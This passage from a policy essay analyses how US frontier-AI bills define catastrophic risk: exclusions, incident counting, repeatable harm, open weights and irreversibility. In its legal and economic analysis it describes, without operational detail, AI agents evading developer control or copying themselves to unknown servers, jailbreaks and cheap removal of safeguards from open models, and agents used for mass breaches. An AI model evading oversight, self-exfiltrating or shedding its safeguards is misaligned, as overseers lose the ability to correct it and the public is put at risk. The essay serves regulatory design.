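That wording has a flaw, however. The sponsors' summary says "not otherwise publicly available", but the US House of Representatives text omits "otherwise". Under a literal reading of the House text, a model's help becomes publicly available as soon as anyone can subscribe to the model. A court would probably reject this reading because it would leave the clause with almost nothing to cover. The outcome is less clear when a rival's model already offers the same help. The developer could argue that its own model adds no danger. That may be true of one company considered alone, but if every developer can point to another's model, none has to assess the risk. The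 exclusion for public information avoids this problem by requiring a source "other than a foundation model", and Congress could add those words to the weapons route.

The FRONTIER Act fills a large gap in SB 53 by adding cyber weapons. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if it happens without meaningful human oversight or if the model evades control. If a gang uses an obedient model to write malware and directs each step, the gang is providing that oversight, so SB 53 doesn't cover the attack, even if it closes many hospitals. The FRONTIER Act covers the same attack if the malware is a "cyber weapon", but that isn't one of the 22 terms the bill defines. Stuxnet, a worm that reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, would surely qualify. A newly discovered software flaw or a convincing set of phishing emails might not, though either can begin an equally destructive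 attack.

The word "weapon" also suggests an intent to harm. If a vaccine laboratory used a model to modify a virus and the virus escaped, the model would have helped create a pathogen but arguably not a weapon. Chin's outline of the risk describes the harmful event as the release of an "agent", which would cover accidents as well as attacks.

### Autonomous conduct and evasion

The statutory autonomous-conduct route is broader than the usual list of risk domains. In June the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed the areas of concern as cybersecurity, biosecurity, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An AI agent that stole $2 billion by sending false invoices would not clearly fit any of these, but the autonomous-conduct route would cover it because it includes theft by false pretence.

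To apply this route, a court has to imagine that a person did what the model did. After the July OpenAI incident, the Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) likewise described the model's actions as possible white-collar felonies "if it were human".

The comparison works less well for murder, because murder depends on a state of mind and neither text explains how to attribute one to a model. Suppose an AI agent running a water plant misreads a sensor, adds too much of a chemical and kills 60 people. A human operator who made that mistake might be guilty of manslaughter or of no crime, and manslaughter isn't on the list. Arson and sabotage are missing too. An agent that hacked into a power grid and shut it down would have committed a cyberattack, but a developer could argue that the shutdown wasn't a cyberattack if the grid's owner had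 given the agent access to the controls. A drafter could cover these cases by replacing the list of crimes with "conduct that causes death, serious injury or destruction of property".

"Meaningful" oversight is another weak point. A supervisor who approves 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each. If that counts as meaningful, a company can take its agents outside this route by hiring someone to approve actions at that pace. The statute could require that the supervisor understand each action and have enough time to stop it.

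The evasion route isn't limited to particular crimes, so it covers a wide range of behaviour by a model that disobeys its instructions. It could cover the water plant example if the agent ignored an order to stop, but not if the agent was just bad at the job. The verb "evading" also implies that the model itself must act. If thieves steal a model's weights and run it themselves, the developer has lost control, but the model may be obeying its new users. Elsewhere, the FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" a reportable incident without defining it. A court could conclude that this broader phrase includes the theft and that "evading control" does not.

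### Public facts and a usable plan

Both texts exclude risks from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This keeps out trivial cases, since a developer should not have to file an assessment because its model can explain, as a school textbook does, that chlorine is poisonous.

The case is harder when a model assembles scattered facts. For example, a user might want to produce a dangerous pathogen, with the relevant facts spread across five research papers, a patent and an equipment manual. Two of the papers disagree and another omits a step. The model works out which paper is right, supplies the missing step from the manual, puts everything in order and adapts it to the user's equipment. The resulting plan has not been published anywhere, although every fact in it is public.

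A developer would say that the exclusion applies because it refers to "information", and a patient reader could find each piece. Summarising published research is one of the most useful things a model does, and no company can predict which combinations of information will be dangerous. The July bill sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so developers need to know in advance what it covers.

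A regulator would reply that the model's output is the plan, and that nobody can find a substantially similar plan anywhere else. If it were enough for the individual facts to be public, the word "form" would add nothing, and the exclusion would cover most technical help with weapons, since most such help can be broken down into published science. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown pathways to bioweapons. The concern was that they could make steps in known pathways easier. The developer's reading could therefore have excluded from the statute most of the biological danger it exists to address.

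The regulator has the better argument, but taken too far it would cover even a summary of one review article, since that also puts public facts into a new form. A sensible test is how much work the model saves. The public version is substantially similar if a novice with a search engine could produce the plan in an afternoon, but not if it would take two years and a doctorate. A drafter could write that the exclusion "does not apply where a model selects, corrects, combines or adapts public information in a way that materially increases a person's ability to cause the harm". Developers would still face some uncertainty, but they could reduce it by comparing what people achieve with and without the model.

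This wording would still leave at least two gaps in the exclusion. If someone posts the model's plan on a forum, the plan becomes available from a source other than a foundation model, and the next developer can rely on the exclusion. The statute should disregard material that a model originally produced. A complete recipe in an obscure archive also counts as public, even if a chatbot shows it to thousands of people who would not otherwise have found it. Legislators may decide to accept this second gap, because closing it would make developers responsible for repeating what anyone can read.

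### Government activity and material contribution

Both texts also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". Without this exclusion, a developer that supplied the armed forces might have to treat a lawful military operation as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state police forces or foreign armies.

Accidents during lawful operations are harder to classify. Suppose a military AI agent misidentifies a target and kills 60 civilians. The developer could argue that the operation was lawful and leave such failures out of its risk assessments, even if its civilian products have the same defect. Military use has already led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, after the company questioned how the military was using its AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A narrower exclusion would cover only the effects the government intended, so malfunctions and loss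 of control would still count.

The remaining exclusion covers a model that works with other software but does not "materially contribute" to the harm. It is redundant, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, though it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products. But AI agents almost always work through other software, so the clause should not become a reason to demand stronger proof in those cases.

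The test can be difficult to apply in biology. Chin finds the risk clearer when people combine language models with specialised biological tools than when they use language models alone. A specialised tool usually falls outside both laws, which cover only models with broad training data and general uses. Whether either law applies therefore depends on what the language model contributed.

Suppose an attacker uses such a tool to design a toxin. A language model that only translates the tool's manual contributes little, because any translation program would do. If the model picks the one workable design out of 500 and explains how to produce it, it contributes materially, even though the design tool made the design. It is harder to classify a model that only fixes an installation error, because this is ordinary technical support but the attacker would have given up without it. A drafter could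 resolve this by asking whether the model made the harm substantially more likely, larger or sooner than ordinary tools would have. The installation help would then count only if the attacker could not have got it from an ordinary source such as a support forum.

Some bills also exclude incidents because of where they happen. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests in which developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so the bill might not cover it. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes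 a model's development and internal use, so an escape from a test can count if the threatened harm is large enough. A better exclusion would apply only to behaviour that stays inside the test.

### What a list of sudden events leaves out

Each statutory route requires a model to do something during a single incident. Chin's comparison includes risks that do not work this way. Besides reach, it compares risks by intent, competence (whether a model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful), who acts, whether one agent or several cause the harm, whether the causal path is linear, and whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect. The table shows four of these, and its last column applies the FRONTIER Act to each risk.

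| Risk | Intent | Who acts | Agents | Causal path | FRONTIER Act routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Intentional | Humans | One | Linear | Covered |
| Cyberattack | Intentional | Varies | One | Linear | Mostly covered |
| Sudden loss of control | Varies | AI | One | Linear | Covered |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Varies | Several | Non-linear | Mostly omitted |
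| Environmental | Unintentional | Varies | Varies | Linear | Omitted |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Varies | Varies | Non-linear | Omitted |

Leading AI companies usually test their models for the three risks the bill covers. This makes the duties easier to carry out, but it also means the bill adds little pressure to look for other dangers.

The dimensions work better as a checklist than as statutory language. Chin acknowledges that they are subjective, and the paper is inconsistent in rating the competence involved in gradual loss of control, which is variable in the discussion but competent in the summary table. Still, a drafter using them would notice that the American texts never specify whether accidents count. Whether they do affects what developers should do, since Chin pairs deliberate misuse with customer checks and stronger security, and unintentional harm with accountability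 and the study of failures.

The statutory routes mostly concern models that are good at something harmful, so they don't cover the water plant accident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Such liability could provide a remedy for accidents like this one without a list of routes, but only after people had been hurt.

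Two of the six risks differ in how quickly they develop, although onset is not one of the seven dimensions. In a sudden loss of control, one AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and acts against them. In a gradual loss of control, smaller disruptions weaken society until some event sets off a catastrophe. Chin gives the example of an economy in which AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford to live, which could happen without any model attacking anyone or evading human control.

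The paper's precedent for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. Traders had spent years handing decisions to automated trading programs. A large sell order set off selling by those programs, and US share indices lost almost $1 trillion before rebounding, all in less than half an hour. If frontier models caused a similar crash today, the FRONTIER Act's definition would probably not cover it, because the models would be trading as their owners intended and the bill does not count falls in share prices as a loss of property. The bill's routes also refer to "a frontier model", while the harm in such a crash comes from many systems reacting to one another. Writing "one or more frontier models" would help with this last problem.

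Leaving out environmental and geopolitical risks is easy to defend, because emissions from data centres don't depend on what a model can do, and a developer can't test a model for its tendency to start an arms race. Gradual loss of control is a more serious omission, but adding it to the list would achieve little. Chin considers it hard to prevent during development, because the general abilities that cause it also make AI useful. A developer told to assess the risk would probably give only a short, vague answer.

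Legislators can instead regulate the conditions that precede a loss of control. The SAFE AI Act draft would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast models' capabilities grow and require minimum levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such limits are especially suited to sudden loss of control because, according to Chin, most of the useful precautions come before the event, including halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. The limits could also slow a gradual loss of control, which the single-incident requirement would still exclude even if Congress added it to the list of routes.

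## Replicability: whether the harm can be repeated cheaply

Once an attacker has paid to find a software flaw and write a tool that exploits it, they can reuse the tool for little more than the cost of computing time and give it to other people for free. Model weights are just as easy to copy, and so is a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. By contrast, an explosion at a chemical plant does little to make another one easier, because a second explosion needs a second plant with similar faults.

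Suppose an attack tool costs $1 million to develop and $500 per use. A thousand attacks then cost $1.5 million, or $1,500 each, and anyone who receives a copy of the tool pays only the $500 per use. A small first incident can therefore lead people to underestimate the harm that follows.

Instructions for growing a pathogen can be copied like any other file, but each attacker still needs equipment, materials and some manual skill. A biological attack is therefore harder to repeat than a cyberattack, unless the pathogen is contagious and spreads on its own.

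Scientists also use "replicable" to describe a test result that other people can reproduce. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". A harm can be cheap to repeat even when the test that revealed it is hard to reproduce. If a model completes a hack in one run out of 100, a second laboratory that tries 20 times will probably see nothing, but an attacker who pays $10 per attempt can still expect a success for about $1,000. A statute can avoid confusing the two meanings by using the terms "repeatable harm" and "reproducible test".

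### Repetition, copying and shared flaws

A harm can recur because one attacker keeps going, because other attackers copy the method, or because one flaw causes failures in many places at once. Police can arrest a lone attacker, and a developer can close the attacker's account. Neither step stops other people from using the method once it is on a public forum, so the developer then has to block the method itself.

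A shared flaw can cause repeated harm without an attacker. The legal scholar Noam Kolt pointed out that one general-purpose model can underlie many applications, some of them in high-stakes settings, so a failure in the model could be catastrophic. Engineers and insurers call failures with a common source "correlated".

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year, and each failure costs $2 million. If the systems fail independently, about ten fail each year and the yearly loss stays close to $20 million. The chance of all 1,000 failing in the same year is 1 in 10^2000. If every hospital uses the same model and the fault lies in that model, they all fail together, so each year there is a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss and a 99% chance of no loss. Expected harm is $20 million a year in both cases, but only the shared model has a realistic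 chance of causing a loss above the $1 billion threshold.

American definitions work fairly well for counting this kind of failure, because a thousand simultaneous breakdowns look like one event. The harm would still have to come about in one of the listed ways, and harm from an ordinary malfunction often doesn't. The definitions work much less well for attacks that come one after another.

### What is a single incident?

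The single-incident requirement in *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) also appears in the FRONTIER Act. New York added it to the RAISE Act only in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

None of the three texts defines "incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same omission in the EU AI Act, and draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) acknowledge it. The gap matters less in Europe, where one death is enough to make an incident "serious", than in the American laws, where the size threshold depends on how "incident" is defined. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model.

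A criminal gang could tell AI agents to break into companies and leave them to work unsupervised. If the agents breached 1,000 companies over 100 days and each company lost $2 million, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold.

If each breach counts as a separate incident, the largest is one five-hundredth of the required size, so none qualifies. The victims would probably count this way, since each suffered one break-in.

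The wording also supports a broader reading, because the clause ties the incident to what the model does rather than to who gets hurt. If the gang gave one instruction and the agents worked through a list, a court could treat the whole run as one incident. Few people would describe the Morris worm, a self-copying program that got out of control in 1988, as thousands of separate incidents. But if the gang restarted its agents for each company, the same reading would produce 1,000 incidents. A developer's duties would then depend, oddly, on how the criminals organised their work.

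A third possibility is to group the breaches by cause, for example because they all relied on the same jailbreak. This reading is the hardest to defend in California. The drafters of SB 53 deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct", and SB 1047 had expressly counted damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. A court would probably conclude that the legislature chose not to include a series.

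The requirement matters more after an attack than before a release. A model whose agents can breach 1,000 companies could quite possibly do $1 billion of damage to one large target, in which case its developer has to assess the cyber risk anyway. After the breaches, though, SB 53 requires a report of harm only if a catastrophic risk has materialised or the event fits one of three other categories, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Breaches by a gang whose agents follow its instructions may not fit any of these categories.

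Three of the four categories of reportable incident in the US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act require no harm, so federal officials would hear about stolen weights and escaped agents regardless of whether they caused any. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. A pattern of small incidents might be obvious to officials and still give the commerce secretary no basis for an emergency order.

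### Ways to count repeated harm

Simply deleting "single" would go too far. If people used a popular model to commit 500,001 frauds of $2,000 each, the total would pass $1 billion, and a law meant for catastrophes would cover ordinary fraud. Separate incidents also give people a chance to respond, since a developer that learns of the first ten breaches may be able to prevent the next 990. They don't have that chance when the breaches come faster than anyone can react.

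**A common-cause rule** would add up harms that share a source. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) already does this for cloud providers, search engines and other digital services. It treats small incidents as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together cost the company more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

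It is hard to decide what counts as the common cause. The 1,000 breaches might share a jailbreak, a flaw in the victims' software, or only the use of a model that is good at hacking. If the model's general ability counts as a cause, almost every crime committed with it belongs to one enormous incident. If only a specific software flaw counts, a gang can stay below the threshold by switching flaws. Someone also has to investigate the breaches before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

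**A time window** is easier to apply but more arbitrary. If the gang spread its breaches evenly over two years, a six-month window would catch 250 of them, worth $500 million. A 12-month window would catch 500, worth exactly $1 billion, one breach short of "more than" $1 billion. Used alone, a window also adds together unrelated crimes. The window's length could be based on how long defenders need to respond, which fits the purpose better but is harder for a developer to know in advance.

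**A campaign rule** would count a series of related attacks as one. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2023), adopted a version of this in its rules on when listed companies must disclose cyberattacks. It had first proposed that companies add up incidents that were too small to disclose individually. Companies objected that this was vague, and one commenter warned that cyber incidents are so common that a strict reading would flood shareholders with meaningless reports. The SEC dropped the proposal, partly because companies might have had to monitor every trivial event, but it extended the definition of an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". Its examples include one attacker making many small attacks on the same company and several attackers exploiting the same vulnerability, so the phrase covers copying as well as repetition. The drawback is that it is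 unclear what "related" means. Commenters had suggested limiting it to the same attacker or the same vulnerability, and looking back only one or two years.

The European and SEC rules are easier to apply than an AI version would be because each company counts only incidents that affect itself. In the gang example, each victim knows about one breach, and the developer might see 1,000 suspicious sessions but not the losses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested reporting rules against hypothetical cases and found this problem: developers could see a model giving dangerous help but not the harm that followed outside their systems. Automated monitoring does not fully solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

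So a government office would have to add up the harm, using reports from victims as well as developers. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, but it covers only events that already qualify as critical, so 1,000 small breaches might never appear in it.

A workable clause could cover "a single incident, or a series of incidents within 12 months that share an attacker, a method of misuse or a flaw in the model". To exclude ordinary crime, it should count only the harm that the model added. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI enables in its risk models. If 600 of the 1,000 breaches would have happened anyway, the model added 400, worth $800 million, and the series falls below the threshold. Nobody can directly observe how many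 breaches the model added, so developers and regulators will argue about the number. The paper would base misuse thresholds on expected harm, which removes the need to count incidents but relies even more on estimates.

### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator can use four quantities to estimate roughly whether a harm is repeatable, without waiting for 1,000 breaches. The values below are invented to match the gang example.

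| Quantity | Who could measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per further attempt | The developer, in tests | $50, with a 10% chance of success |
| Skill required | The developer or outside evaluators, in trials with novices | Low enough for ten gangs to copy the method |
| Exposed targets | Security agencies, by scanning the internet | 20,000 systems |
| Time until defenders can patch | Software makers and system owners | 100 days |

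If one gang makes 100 attempts a day for 100 days, 1,000 of its 10,000 attempts succeed. It spends $500,000 and causes $2 billion of damage. If defenders patch in ten days instead of 100, the gang breaches only 100 companies and the damage falls to $200 million.

But if ten gangs copy the method, they make 1,000 attempts a day and breach 1,000 companies between them even with the ten-day patch, which cancels out the tenfold improvement in defence. The skill requirement therefore deserves as much attention as the cost, because it limits how many people can copy the method. With the slower patch, the ten gangs would try all 20,000 systems within 20 days and breach 2,000 of them, so the number of targets would limit the number of breaches.

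The arithmetic is crude because it ignores that attackers learn from failure and that targets differ in value. But developers only have to provide what they can test, mainly cost, success rate and skill. The outside world's exposure is left to people who can measure it.

### Openly released weights

All four quantities change when a developer publishes a model's weights. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse, block a jailbreak for every user at once and ban accounts. The developer has none of these controls over copies that people download and run themselves, and nobody can recall those copies.

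In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an October 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that open models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones. Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards costs hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most. People routinely do this and upload the result. A search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, finds about 15,000 "uncensored" versions. Casper expected an open model to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

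The figure of 15,000 shows how easily people remove safeguards. It doesn't measure how many dangerous models exist, since a weak model may do little harm even if it never refuses a request. It also shows that others can reuse one person's work, which lowers both the skill required and the cost. A shared flaw is also harder to fix, because each business running its own copy has to install the correction.

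Existing law only partly addresses this. SB 53 counts making a model available for "copying" as deployment, so an open release triggers the usual disclosures. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. But under both, the person who strips out the safeguards for $1,000 is not a "frontier developer", because that term covers only those who used enormous computing power for training. These laws can therefore address the risk only at the original release.

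A drafter could require developers to test an open model with its safeguards removed, since that is a version people will use. SB 1047 came close to this, as it would have required developers to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. Adding one would make some useful open models appear dangerous in testing, and their developers might decide not to release them.

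Keeping weights closed doesn't end the problem either, because someone may steal them. Experts at a July 2025 roundtable worried that many leading AI companies had security closer to a university's or a startup's than to the kind that protects sensitive national technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026).

### When defences spread too

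Copying also helps defenders. A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines. A model that finds flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who fix them. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that security will depend on spreading defensive AI across firms and eventually to individuals. He worries that central oversight by a few licensed auditors would slow that spread.

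Some of the experts at the roundtable shared his optimism about software. One expected AI to let defenders close vulnerabilities too quickly for attackers to keep up. They were less hopeful about phishing and impersonation, which target people's trust and can't be patched. They also found that organisations were slow to adopt defensive tools because of compliance rules, integration costs and staff who already had too many alerts. A company that invests in security also pays the full cost of a benefit it shares with others.

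The same group thought that AI had so far changed attacks only gradually. That view is now out of date. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from four leading developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. There is less reason to think the obstacles to defence have disappeared.

Defence is most likely to keep pace when one party can fix the problem for everybody, as a browser maker can with an automatic update. It is much slower when thousands of hospitals or factories must each test and install the patch. Even if 95% of the 20,000 exposed systems receive the patch immediately, 1,000 remain open, and attackers who keep trying could still cause up to $2 billion of damage. The gap between having a fix and deploying it is wider in biology, because a vaccine recipe can be copied for free but every dose has to be manufactured.

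If open models trail closed ones by six months, developers can give defenders early access to a closed model and let them fix the flaws it finds before attackers have anything comparable. If the most capable model is released openly, both sides get it on the same day, and attackers can usually start sooner because they don't need anyone's approval to install it.

Stout's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid rules that keep defensive tools away from defenders, but it doesn't justify ignoring repeated harm. A regulator that asks for patching times can give credit for defences that work. If a developer helped the owners of vulnerable systems to patch them before release, it could show that fewer targets remained exposed, which would lower its assessed risk.

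## Irreversibility: whether the harm can be undone

A software patch can stop attackers from repeating an attack, but it can't restore lost medical records or revive a patient who died while a hospital's computers were down. A drafter also needs to know how much of the harm people can repair, how long that takes and what it costs.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests placing harms on a continuum of irreversibility according to what restoration would cost, whereas statutes tend to treat irreversibility as a yes-or-no property. Suppose ransomware locks the records of two hospitals. One has good backups and restores everything in three days for $200,000. The other has no backups and spends eight months and $15 million piecing records together from paper files. The second attack is harder to reverse because recovery takes more time and money, and the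 loss of the hospital's old scans is permanent.

Sunstein concludes that irreversibility, in its everyday sense, matters because it makes an already serious harm worse. Permanence alone is a poor reason to regulate, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. Taken literally, irreversibility covers everything, because time only runs forward. Someone who plays tennis instead of working, for example, can't get that afternoon back.

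SB 53's casualty threshold indirectly captures some irreversibility, because deaths and many serious injuries are permanent. Its property threshold does not distinguish between recoverable and permanent losses. A theft of $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency could meet it even if police recovered the money a week later, while an attack that destroyed $700 million of irreplaceable research data would fall short. A drafter could set a lower monetary threshold for permanent losses.

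The EU AI Act requires companies to report "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as one type of "serious incident", as quoted in DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance treats a disruption as serious if it imminently threatens life or physical safety. It treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt or essential data such as patient records can't be restored. People can rebuild a power station, so the draft's "irreversible" includes some damage that is repairable but slow and expensive to repair. DLA Piper lists rebuilding as a sign that a disruption is serious, which shows that the two ideas are hard to separate.

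Because the Act says "and", a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. If an AI system blacked out a city for two days before engineers restored power, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible. The provider might have to report it only if someone had died or been badly hurt, or if it had seriously damaged property or the environment. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the draft covers reporting only for what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. The rules for the first group of high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

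A clearer clause would set limits on the time and cost of restoration. For example, damage could count as irreversible if the owner cannot restore the property or service to substantially its previous condition within 90 days, or can do so only by spending more than half its value. The time limit would need to be much shorter for water and electricity.

### Permanent harms and permanent acts

Whether something is irreversible also depends on what one is describing, so with AI it helps to separate the harm, the act that made it possible, and the power to intervene afterwards.

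| Event | Can anyone undo the harm? | Can anyone undo the act? | Can the developer still intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model gives wrong tax advice to thousands of customers | Mostly, with refunds | Yes, by withdrawing the model | Yes |
| A hosted model gives medical advice that kills a patient | No | Yes, by withdrawing the model | Yes |
| A developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, which nobody has misused yet | No harm so far | No | No, except by warning people |
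| An AI agent copies itself to servers its developer can't find | No harm so far | Only if someone finds every copy | No |

A definition based only on harm done would rank the medical case as the worst of the four, because somebody has died. But the developer can prevent further deaths by promptly withdrawing the model. The published weights have hurt nobody, but their developer can't recall them. Duties that begin only once somebody is hurt come too late for the last two cases, so some laws impose duties earlier.

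An irreversible act isn't necessarily a bad one. Most published model weights will never contribute to a catastrophe, and publication has a permanent benefit, since no company can later take the model away from researchers who rely on it. The case for special duties depends on a realistic prospect of serious harm. Where that prospect exists, developers should check the model before they publish its weights.

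### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the logic of such checks while studying forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict it. In their example, which Sunstein recounts, the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting. Preserving the forest this year leaves the option of cutting it next year, whereas clear-cutting it cannot be undone. When better information about the forest's value is expected, it is worth giving up something to keep the choice open.

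Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set this out as a choice over two periods. The owner of some land either develops or preserves it in the first period. At the start of the second, the owner learns how valuable each use really is and, if the land is still undeveloped, chooses again. The two options are worth:

- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]
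- Preserve now: B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0), B₂(1))]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, 1 stands for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and E means the expected value. Only the second line contains "max", because only an owner who has preserved the land can still pick the better use after learning the facts. If the owner expected to learn nothing, that term would become max(E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]), the expected benefit of the use that looks better on average. This new term can never be larger than the original, and the difference between them is the option value. The option value does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even an owner who cares only about averages should sometimes wait.

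The same model applies to a decision to release an AI system. Suppose a release brings benefits worth 10 now, in units such as billions of dollars. There is a 90% chance that the system proves safe and brings another 10 later, and a 10% chance that it proves dangerous and instead causes harm costing 15 per period. For simplicity, future amounts count as much as present ones.

| Choice | Harm stops after one period | Harm lasts ten periods |
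|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 9 − 1.5 = 17.5 | 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 |
| Wait, learn whether it is safe, then decide | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 | 0 |

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and has an expected value of 9, because the developer then releases the system only if it is safe. If the harm lasts one period, releasing now is much better. If it lasts ten, waiting is better by 5. The probability of danger is 10% and the harm per period is the same in both cases, so only the duration of the harm changes the best choice. Waiting becomes better somewhere between six and seven periods, so a regulator would often need only a rough estimate of the duration.

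Either column could describe the same model, depending on how the developer releases it. The left column applies if the developer offers the model as a hosted service and can withdraw it, while the right column is closer if the developer publishes the weights. A law can therefore reasonably allow a hosted release of a model while requiring more evidence before anyone publishes its weights.

The bottom row of the table shows that waiting is worthwhile only if it brings new information. When the harm lasts ten periods and waiting brings no information, a developer who waits would do best never to release, which is worth 0, so releasing now, which is worth 4, is better. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise treats the chance to gather new information as a third condition for waiting to be worthwhile, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

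The information gained by waiting must also be reliable. If tests during the wait detected only half of dangerous systems, waiting would be worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, again less than the value of releasing now. In this example, tests that never flag a safe system as dangerous must detect more than two-thirds of the dangerous ones to justify the delay. A law that orders a developer to wait should therefore specify what to test during the delay.

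Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for some AI risks, since a laboratory can test whether an unreleased model helps novices with dangerous biology. But some faults appear only when many people use a system for real work, so withholding it would not reveal them.

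A limited release can help with those faults. Suppose the developer first gives supervised access to a few thousand users, which brings benefits of 4 and shows whether the system is safe before serious harm occurs. The developer then releases it widely only if it is safe, so the plan is worth 4 + 9 = 13. When the harm would last ten periods, this is better than either releasing the system widely at once or waiting without any release. The plan works only if the developer can withdraw access, so it isn't an option once the weights are public.

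### Precaution against permanent and catastrophic harm

Environmental treaties had already linked irreversibility to early action. The Rio Declaration of 1992 provides that, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This test is much broader than the AI Act's because it uses "or" instead of "and", so a threat of serious damage is enough even if the damage could be repaired.

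Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) replaces the general idea with two narrower principles. Under the first, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should give up money or something else now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. For example, a government could accept a six-month delay, or a developer could keep a shutdown mechanism that makes its product slightly slower. Sunstein calls the extra amount worth giving up an "irreversibility premium". In the ten-period example, the premium is at most 5, the difference between waiting and releasing now, so the principle doesn't justify giving up more than that.

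Cass Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk follows this principle almost entirely. But a catastrophe can be mostly reversible, as a $50 billion outage would be if engineers fully repaired it within a month. Publishing the weights of a moderately dangerous model would be irreversible, though it might never lead to a catastrophe. A drafter who also accepts Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle could keep the size threshold for most duties and add a narrower duty to assess the risk before any step that nobody can reverse.

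Irreversibility has a second meaning, which this arithmetic misses. Sunstein argues that when people object to the extinction of a species, they mean that the loss is large, but also that something unique has gone and that money does not measure it properly. He doesn't conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, and he accepts that no particular policy follows from this way of thinking. Deaths and the loss of a society's ability to govern itself are also irreversible in this sense, and a serious loss of control over AI could cause both.

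The July text of the FRONTIER Act has auditors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. An auditor could convert both to dollars and report one net figure. Congress could instead require the auditor to list separately any losses that no payment could replace, so that officials see what they would give up for the benefits.

### Why paying afterwards falls short

Lawsuits compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful, but irreversible harm weakens both effects. An opinion piece from autumn 2026 in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for a harm afterwards, and that no one can pay for a catastrophe. It proposes that Congress license frontier developers and give a public authority the power to halt their work.

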